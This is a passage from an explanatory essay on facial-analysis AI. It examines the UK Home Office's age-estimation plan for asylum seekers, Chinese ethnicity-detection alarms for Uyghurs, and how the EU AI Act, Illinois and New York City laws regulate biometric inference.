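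|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.2% |

With a threshold of 25, the software would class only about one 17-year-old in 37 as an adult, but also only one 20-year-old in eight. A young-looking adult in a shop can show a passport, but an asylum seeker without papers needs an assessment by social workers. A high threshold would therefore send most people of about 20 to local authorities, which would reduce the savings that made the technology attractive. A threshold of 18 would send fewer adults to local authorities, but the software would class most 16-year-olds in border photographs as adults.

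The threshold also affects the gap between groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated that with a threshold of 18, the newer Cognitec software was more than twice as likely to misclassify a 16-year-old as an adult if the child was West African rather than Eastern European. With a threshold of 24, it misclassified fewer children overall, but West African 16-year-olds were more than ten times as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be misclassified.

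An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the software's estimates for 16-year-olds average 19 in group A and 16 in group B, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years in both. Out of 1,000 16-year-olds in each group, it would class these numbers as adults:

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 631 | 252 | 379 | 2.5 |
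| 21 | 252 | 48 | 204 | 5.3 |
| 24 | 48 | 4 | 44 | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 24 protects children in both groups and shrinks the difference in errors between them from 379 children to 44. The ratio rises because group B's errors fall almost to zero, so it is a poor reason to keep the threshold at 18, which would harm far more children in group A. But it matters who bears the remaining errors, and group A has 48 of the 52. Publishing only the total or only the ratio would be misleading.

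The Home Office could make the error rates more equal by setting a different threshold for each region of birth. Officers would then have to apply different rules to different nationalities, often with only the person's own statement as evidence of where he came from.

### Checking each group separately

In the table of results for Cognitec's earlier software, 2.7 per cent of 17-year-olds overall reached the threshold of 25, but Hanaoka and colleagues found that the figure was 8 per cent for East African girls, 0.6 per cent for East African boys and zero for Eastern European boys. The samples were small, so the true rate for East African girls could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower, but the difference between them and the boys is too large to attribute to chance.

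Hanaoka and colleagues also warn against judging this kind of software by its average error. Suppose one program overestimates every 17-year-old's age by two years, while another is exactly right for 80% of them and ten years too high for the other 20%. Both have an average error of two years. With a threshold of 25, the first program would class none of these children as adults, while the second would class 20% of them as adults.

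They also warn that a test's result depends on the mix of ages in it. Older teenagers are much more likely than younger ones to reach the threshold, so a developer could improve the overall result by including more 14-year-olds. Most unaccompanied children who claim asylum in Britain are 16 or 17. A useful audit would take photographs like those from the British border and count, for each nationality, sex and year of age, how many children the software would class as adults. For some groups, the Home Office may have few photographs of people whose ages are reliably known, and it would then have to admit that it doesn't know the error rate.

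### The replies

The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" that "does not replace or overrule human judgement". It said officers would always treat people whose age was uncertain as children until further assessment.

Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch is not reassured by this because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plans. The consortium of charities accepts that the software might help with initial decisions, but says officials should never use it as the sole or decisive reason to class someone as an adult.

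The Home Office could turn that principle into a one-way rule. If two officers thought someone was an adult but the software estimated his age as under 20, for example, they would have to send him for a full assessment. They could never cite a high estimate as evidence that he was an adult. Because the software tends to overestimate teenagers' ages, a low estimate is more informative than a high one. The rule could protect some children from a wrong decision, but fewer of those whose ages the software overestimates most.

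Cognitec said it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It told Lighthouse Reports that all the algorithms in NIST's tests show demographic bias, that the causes are complex and "often related to image quality issues", and that it is working to reduce its own. Image quality can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier version's error rates differed between regions even on the office photographs, which were taken under controlled lighting.

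The company also said its algorithm had low bias compared with similarly accurate ones. The evidence for the earlier version is mixed. Hanaoka and colleagues measure inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same error rate. With a threshold of 25, three algorithms misclassified fewer 17-year-olds than Cognitec's did. Among 17-year-old boys from six regions, Cognitec's coefficient was 0.53, better than the 0.58, 0.66 and 0.75 of those three. When Hanaoka and colleagues compared both sexes from three regions, Cognitec's coefficient was 0.74, and two of the three did better, with 0.59 and 0.65.

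Cognitec (2025) had earlier advertised the best average ranking in NIST's tests across sexes and regions. Its algorithm may well have been among the best available, but a ranking can't show whether any algorithm is good enough to help decide where a child will live. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms. The large errors that Lighthouse Reports found came from one of these algorithms.

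### Is this phrenology?

A co-founder of the campaign group Migration and Tech Monitor compared the software to phrenology, saying it "similarly relied on categorising physical features to determine age". Biometric Update rightly calls this comparison dubious. Age is a real quantity that visibly changes the face, and an estimate can be checked against a date of birth, whereas phrenologists could explain away any failure. NIST can therefore count Cognitec's mistakes, and those counts are the critics' strongest evidence.

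The comparison also obscures what is wrong with the plan, a problem Stinson sees in phrenology analogies generally. Better software could meet the objection that the software makes too many mistakes, but an objection to officials deciding a child's future from a face at all would apply equally to the two officers who do so now.

But age is easy to check only for people with documents, and officers would use the software on people without them. A developer can show that it works on visa applicants, but the Home Office then has to assume that it works as well on a boy who has crossed the Sahara and the Channel and doesn't know his birthday. The boundary at 18 is also a legal one that no bodily change marks, so even a very good estimate would fail to distinguish many 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds.

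### The disbanded committee and the outside review

The Home Office had a panel of outside specialists, the Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee (AESAC), that might have examined these problems. According to its official page, the committee's main function is to give the department's chief scientific adviser independent advice on estimating the age of living people. Its seven members included a forensic anthropologist and an MRI radiographer.

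In October 2024, a member said the committee might not have had enough time to review all the papers it had received, according to minutes published by AESAC (2025). Home Office staff agreed to supply the rates of false positives and false negatives once they had tested the software. On 17 July 2025, members raised concerns about the statistics in the internal test and offered to review it in writing if officials formally asked (AESAC, 2025). When ministers announced the plan five days later, the Home Office had already disbanded the committee.

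Tim Cole, a medical statistician at University College London and former committee member, said he suspected the department had closed the committee because "we would have been quite damning about it". EIN quotes him as saying members had no opportunity to point out the technology's inadequacies. The minutes show that members did raise concerns with officials, but apparently they never got to deliver the review they had offered. The timing is consistent with Cole's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

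According to Cole, the Home Office argued that the members' expertise was too specialised to be relevant to facial age estimation. He answered that the software interprets biological changes in appearance and the members' background was in biological growth and ageing. An earlier recommendation also counts against the department's argument. AESAC produced a report on DNA testing in response to advice that officials should keep a "watching brief" on new ways of estimating age, including both DNA and facial images.

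The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to review the reports of the Home Office's tests and trials. The laboratory is well placed to find statistical mistakes in the reports, but its review cannot supply the missing evidence if the trials include few photographs of newly arrived children whose ages are reliably known.

Outsiders can't check the evidence unless the department publishes it. Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), a campaign page from October, accuses the Home Secretary of refusing to release the official impact assessments. British law does not clearly require more disclosure. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes oversight of the technology as fragmented between data protection, human rights and equality law. Jha argues that calling the software "assistive" also keeps it outside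 most rules for high-risk AI, which is subject to special requirements in the European Union. According to POST, Parliament has yet to settle whether independent audits should be compulsory and published.

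## Ethnicity detection in surveillance and the laws against it

Some Chinese camera systems have singled out Uyghurs on purpose, whereas any difference in how Britain's age-estimation software treats nationalities would be a fault. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China, where by common estimates the authorities have detained a million or more people since 2017. The software lets police watch for Uyghurs in cities thousands of kilometres from Xinjiang, where few of them live.

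### The "Uyghur alert"

The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. CloudWalk, a face recognition start-up, described on its website a similar system that would send an alarm if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

*Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by IPVM, an American research group that covers video surveillance, describes a test report from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, dated 8 January 2018. The report was marked confidential, but anyone could find it on Huawei's European website through Google. Huawei had supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform, and the start-up Megvii had supplied the face recognition software. Huawei checked dozens of the software's "basic functions", including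 a "Uyghur alert", and recorded that it had passed. The software also passed a test of whether it could determine ethnicity as part of its analysis of facial attributes. The system could scan faces in a crowd and potentially flag Uyghurs for the police, according to a Washington Post article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished in *Huawei tested facial recognition software that could identify minorities, report says*.

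Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. The company said this was only a test and that "it has not seen real-world application". It later said it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the report slander.

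Huawei's answer is partly consistent with the document, since Megvii wrote the face recognition software. But Huawei had checked that the alert worked on its equipment. Megvii's answer is harder to believe, because a function named after an ethnic group is designed to label that group.

IPVM had also identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used Uyghur detection, and found that the country's three largest security camera makers (Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview) all offered it. This evidence dates from 2021 at the latest, so it doesn't show how many cameras use the technology today.

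A "pass" in Huawei's test shows that the software had the function, but not how often it was right. Where Uyghurs are rare, even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag other people. Greater accuracy would at least lead a criminality detector to accuse fewer innocent people, but it would not remedy Uyghur detection, because it would help the police find more people they had no reason to look for. Chinese identity cards state the holder's official ethnic group, which gives developers a ready-made label.

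The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei over the alarms, and a vice-president of Huawei Denmark resigned because he could not explain them. The American government had already imposed sanctions on Megvii in October 2019 over the repression in Xinjiang. Such sanctions can limit access to American parts, such as the Nvidia chips used in Huawei's test.

In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Megvii named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at Schneider Electric, as a member of its ethics committee. He told IPVM that he had declined the invitation and had never joined.

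### Academic papers on recognising ethnicity

Researchers have also published methods for telling Uyghurs from other people. *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, published in a Wiley journal in 2018, describes software trained to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan people apart. The team trained it on photographs they took of more than 300 students from the three groups at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China. In September 2019 four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper. Yves Moreau, a Belgian bioinformatician, has led a wider campaign against papers that profile Chinese minorities by face or DNA.

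Wiley eventually retracted the paper over questions about consent. As with Hashemi and Hall's mugshot study, the retraction left open whether journals should publish such work when it meets the formal requirements. Consent matters, especially for Uyghur students, who may not feel free to refuse a Chinese university. But even a student who freely agrees to be photographed can't consent on behalf of the people police later scan. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of 480 researchers in the field, about seven in ten thought that face recognition research on vulnerable groups such as the Uyghurs could be ethically questionable even with informed consent.

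A retraction also doesn't remove a method from circulation. Megvii had passed Huawei's test more than a year before anyone wrote to Wiley.

### What the European Union bans

The European Union regulates AI mainly through the AI Act, which took effect in stages. Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, lists practices that are illegal altogether, and Article 5(1)(g) deals with sorting people by their bodies. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if five conditions are all met:

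1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system performs biometric categorisation.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. It does so to work out their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation, sex life or membership of a trade union.

The Act defines biometric data broadly to include a person's face, voice, gait and typing rhythm, even if the data isn't good enough to identify anyone. But clothes and accessories don't count, so a camera that picks out women in headscarves falls outside the clause, although a headscarf may reveal a woman's religion more reliably than her face. The Act also exempts categorisation that is a technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that shows a shopper how glasses would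 look on her.

The third condition has already caused confusion. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, treats software that estimates people's age, sex or ethnicity as outside the ban on the grounds that it categorises groups rather than individuals. But the European Commission lists such software as an example of categorising individuals. The Commission's reading seems better, because a camera that counts the people of each ethnic group in a crowd normally has to classify each face first.

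The ban applies whether or not the software works. One of the Commission's examples is a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing someone's religion from their face or tattoos. A regulator doesn't have to settle disputes like the one over Wang and Kosinski's study. An advertiser that uses software to guess from profile pictures which users are gay breaks the law whether the software relies on jaw shape, relies on eyeshadow or performs no better than chance.

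A model trained to find pneumonia may contain information about race, as chest X-ray models do, but the ban would probably not apply because its developer did not build it to infer race. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. European researchers could therefore probably still repeat the sexual orientation studies, although personal data laws would apply.

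### Would the ban cover a Uyghur alert?

Article 5(1)(g) may not ban a European version of the Uyghur alert, because the clause mentions race, while European data protection law protects "racial or ethnic origin". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May for consultation, conclude from this difference that categorising people by ethnic origin is not banned but "high-risk", which means it is legal under certain conditions. They give the example of airport cameras that initially sort passengers by inferred characteristics such as ethnic origin.

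On this reading, a company could argue that "Uyghur" is an ethnic group and not a race. A court might well reject the argument. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's own courts, held in a 2005 case against Russia that race and ethnicity overlap. If the company's real aim was to find Muslims, the ban on inferring religion might apply too. Still, the draft creates a loophole in a case that most people would expect the ban to cover. It also revives an old difficulty, since there is no agreed test for telling an ethnic group from a race. UNESCO's first panel wanted to replace the term "race" with "ethnic group".

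Skin colour causes a similar problem. According to the European Commission, the ban covers a system that claims to deduce race from a voice, but not one that sorts people by skin or eye colour. Suppose a shop's cameras label customers "light", "medium" or "dark", and guards follow those labelled "dark". The software measures only skin colour, but it would single out much the same people as a system that classified them by race. The Future of Privacy Forum raises this concern about systems designed to avoid an explicit inference while producing similar results. Other laws against discrimination would still apply to the shop, but to use them, a customer would first have to find out why the guards were following her.

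### The exception for labelling and filtering

Article 5(1)(g) does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. One reason is bias testing. A company that wants to know whether its face recognition software makes more mistakes with Black people needs to know which photographs show Black people, and whether its collection has too few of them. The Commission also gives medical examples, such as sorting patients' images by skin colour to help diagnose cancer.

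The exception also covers the police. Investigators with a large collection of child abuse images may use software to sort them by sex, age, eye colour or scars, which can help identify a victim or link two cases. The Commission's examples are all of this kind, but the text of the Act is broader. It exempts "any labelling or filtering" of lawfully acquired datasets, as well as "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

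A police force might take those last words as permission to search a month of recorded street video for people of one race. The Commission reads them more narrowly, but its guidelines are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). A live alarm that flags passers-by and a search of stored footage differ little for the person the police then visit, but the alarm is easier to rule out because it classifies people as they walk past instead of organising a dataset.

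### Age, personality and crime

Most of the other systems in the modern cases fall outside Article 5(1)(g) simply because it does not list the traits they infer. Age and personality are not on the list, and neither is a tendency to commit crimes. Other parts of the Act apply to some of them:

| What the software infers | Does Article 5(1)(g) ban it? | Other rule that may apply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
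| Ethnic origin or health | No, on the Commission's draft reading | High-risk duties for biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Age or sex | No | Duty to tell people that software is categorising them | 2 August 2026 |
| Risk that a traveller poses at the border | No | High-risk duties for migration systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Personality of a job applicant | No | High-risk duties for hiring systems | 2 December 2027 |
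| Emotions at work or in education | No | Separate ban in Article 5(1)(f), except for medical or safety uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Risk of committing a crime, from profiling or personal traits alone | No | Separate ban in Article 5(1)(d) | 2 February 2025 |

The ban on crime prediction would probably cover police use of software like Harrisburg University's, which was supposed to identify future criminals from pictures of their faces. Newswav's *Europe bans emotion-tracking artificial intelligence under landmark AI rules* summarises the rule as forbidding police to predict criminal behaviour solely from unverified biometric data. But Article 5(1)(d) allows software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. If detectives had a suspect's fingerprints from the scene, the ban would not necessarily stop them from also consulting a face score.

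The ban on inferring emotions is awkward to apply to video interviews of the kind HireVue once analysed. According to the European Commission, software performs emotion recognition if it concludes that someone is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. An employer could therefore try to score applicants on how often they smile, without naming an emotion. Such a tool would still count as a high-risk hiring system. So would a tool that scored conscientiousness from a photograph, which the ban doesn't cover because conscientiousness is a personality trait, not an emotion.

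Age estimation gets the lightest treatment. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples for companies, places software that keeps minors off gambling sites outside the high-risk biometric category because data protection law does not treat age as sensitive. It also excludes cameras that infer the age and sex of people crossing the EU's border, unless officials use the results to assess the risk those people pose. That exception doesn't clearly cover a system like the Home Office's, which would help decide whether someone gets the protection due to a child. If an EU country adopted such a system, critics would probably have to argue that it belongs under the separate high-risk heading for examining asylum applications. The biometric category depends on the trait rather than the decision, even though a mistake about age does far more harm to a teenager at the border than to a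 customer buying wine.

Since August 2026, organisations that use biometric categorisation must at least tell people about it, and must do so no later than people's first contact with the system. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the example of software that assigns faces to age groups. The organisation must explain how the system works, though the AI Act does not require it to give its reasons. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt from these duties.

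### What "high-risk" requires, and when

A high-risk system is legal, but its developer must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those for biometrics, hiring, policing and migration. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product with its own safety rules, such as a medical device. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

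The delay may have effects that last beyond the new deadline. A company that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor of personality scores therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning the model, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

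Companies can also argue that a system on the high-risk list is harmless enough to be exempt from the duties. According to the European Commission, the developer assesses this itself, but must document the assessment and register the system in a public database. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it should rarely help a company that scores applicants' faces. Authorities can overrule the developer's assessment and fine developers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

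The bans carry much larger penalties, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized", since each country has its own authorities. The Commission's guidelines explain what these authorities could punish, but aren't evidence that they have punished anyone.

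European regulators acted against similar software before the AI Act. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for using software to infer customers' emotions from recorded telephone calls. The authority relied on general data protection law, so it had to examine how the bank justified its use of the recordings, which a regulator enforcing a ban on a listed practice does not have to do.

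### Illinois: consent and private lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that people don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook settled a case over software that suggested names for faces in photographs for $650 million.

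People who think they have a claim under this law can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, which helps explain its visible effects. Job applicants have used it to sue HireVue, and in 2024 a federal judge allowed most of their claims to proceed. Large awards led to a backlash. After a 2023 ruling that a company could be liable for every scan, legislators limited each person to one recovery.

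The Illinois law controls how companies collect biometric data but doesn't restrict what they infer from it. Subject to other laws, a company with valid consent could estimate an applicant's race or personality from a face scan. An applicant who needs the job may feel unable to refuse. The law also may not apply to software that can't identify people. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the numbers Facebook computed from the faces of people without accounts, because those numbers could not be used to identify them. A company whose software estimates age or personality and then discards the image could make the same defence. European lawmakers avoided this problem by not requiring that data be able to identify someone to count as biometric.

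A separate Illinois law, in force since 2020, covers employers who use AI to analyse video interviews. They must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent.

### New York City: compulsory audits

New York City relies on audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which compares the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is

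0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

The law requires ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but sets no minimum that a tool must reach.

This kind of audit can't detect a tool whose scores are meaningless. If a program ignored applicants' faces and scored them at random, it would select every group at about the same rate, so the ratios would be close to 1. A program that scored honesty from the shape of the nose could also get good ratios if its developer adjusted the scores for each group. The audit would check whether the program treated groups equally, but not whether nose shape indicates honesty.

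Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can avoid publishing an embarrassing audit by deciding that its tool is not covered. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report means that an employer has no hiring tool, has an exempt one or is ignoring the law.

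The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had mainly waited for complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that software rejected them.

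### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its Azure Face service that inferred emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up, although no law required it to. New customers lost access immediately and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's responsible AI work, said that scientists do not agree on what emotions are and that it is difficult to generalise from facial expressions across situations and populations. Microsoft also required customers to apply for permission to use its face recognition.

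This was quicker than legislation and went further than the later European ban, which does not cover age or gender. It also applied to every customer of the service worldwide. But it bound only Microsoft, and customers who wanted those features could switch to Amazon, which continued to sell software that estimated age, gender and emotion. Microsoft also made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A blind user may reasonably want to know that the person approaching looks about 60 and is smiling, as a sighted person could see.

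### Should lawmakers ban physiognomic AI outright?

Stark and Hutson think such partial measures are inadequate. They want American lawmakers to reject physiognomic AI as a whole, which they call "oppressive and unjust", and they suggest three legal routes:

- Consumer protection law could treat such products as unfair and deceptive in themselves. A regulator would then not have to prove that a particular company had misled or harmed anyone, as EPIC tried to persuade the FTC that HireVue had.
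- Biometric privacy laws like that of Illinois could prohibit the practice instead of requiring consent.
- Civil rights law could forbid it in "places of public accommodation", such as shops, hotels and restaurants.

They support the ban partly by claiming that these technologies predict no better than random number generators, which is wrong for several systems their definition covers. Software can estimate age and detect illness from faces far better than chance, and Kosinski's predictions of political views, though weak, held up on new photographs. This weakens the case for calling every such product deceptive, since a seller could honestly state its product's error rates. The claim that the practice is unjust does not depend on accuracy, so it would apply equally to a perfect Uyghur detector.

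The more serious problem is that their definition is broad enough to include inferring "body composition" and "capabilities" from physical characteristics. Read literally, it would cover software that detects the early stages of a disease from the way a patient walks. The European Commission uses the same example to illustrate a high-risk system, which a hospital may use if the developer meets the requirements. A ban could exempt medicine, but lawmakers would then have to define what counts as medicine, and the developer of a wellness app that infers depression from a selfie would surely claim the exemption.

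Bias testing, another concern for critics of broad bans, does not always require software that guesses race from a face. Gichoya and colleagues used patients' self-reported race, and NIST compares error rates by the country of birth in official records, so a ban on such software would leave both kinds of test intact. A ban could affect tests on photographs without such records, where testers may use software to estimate the race of the people shown. The results of those tests depend on the accuracy of the estimates, which may itself differ between groups.

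Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, Article 4a lets a wider range of developers and users process sensitive data, such as records of race, to find and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete the data afterwards. They may not give the data to other parties or let them see it. This protects the people in the records, but a strict reading could prevent a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, who would then have to rely on the company's own calculations.
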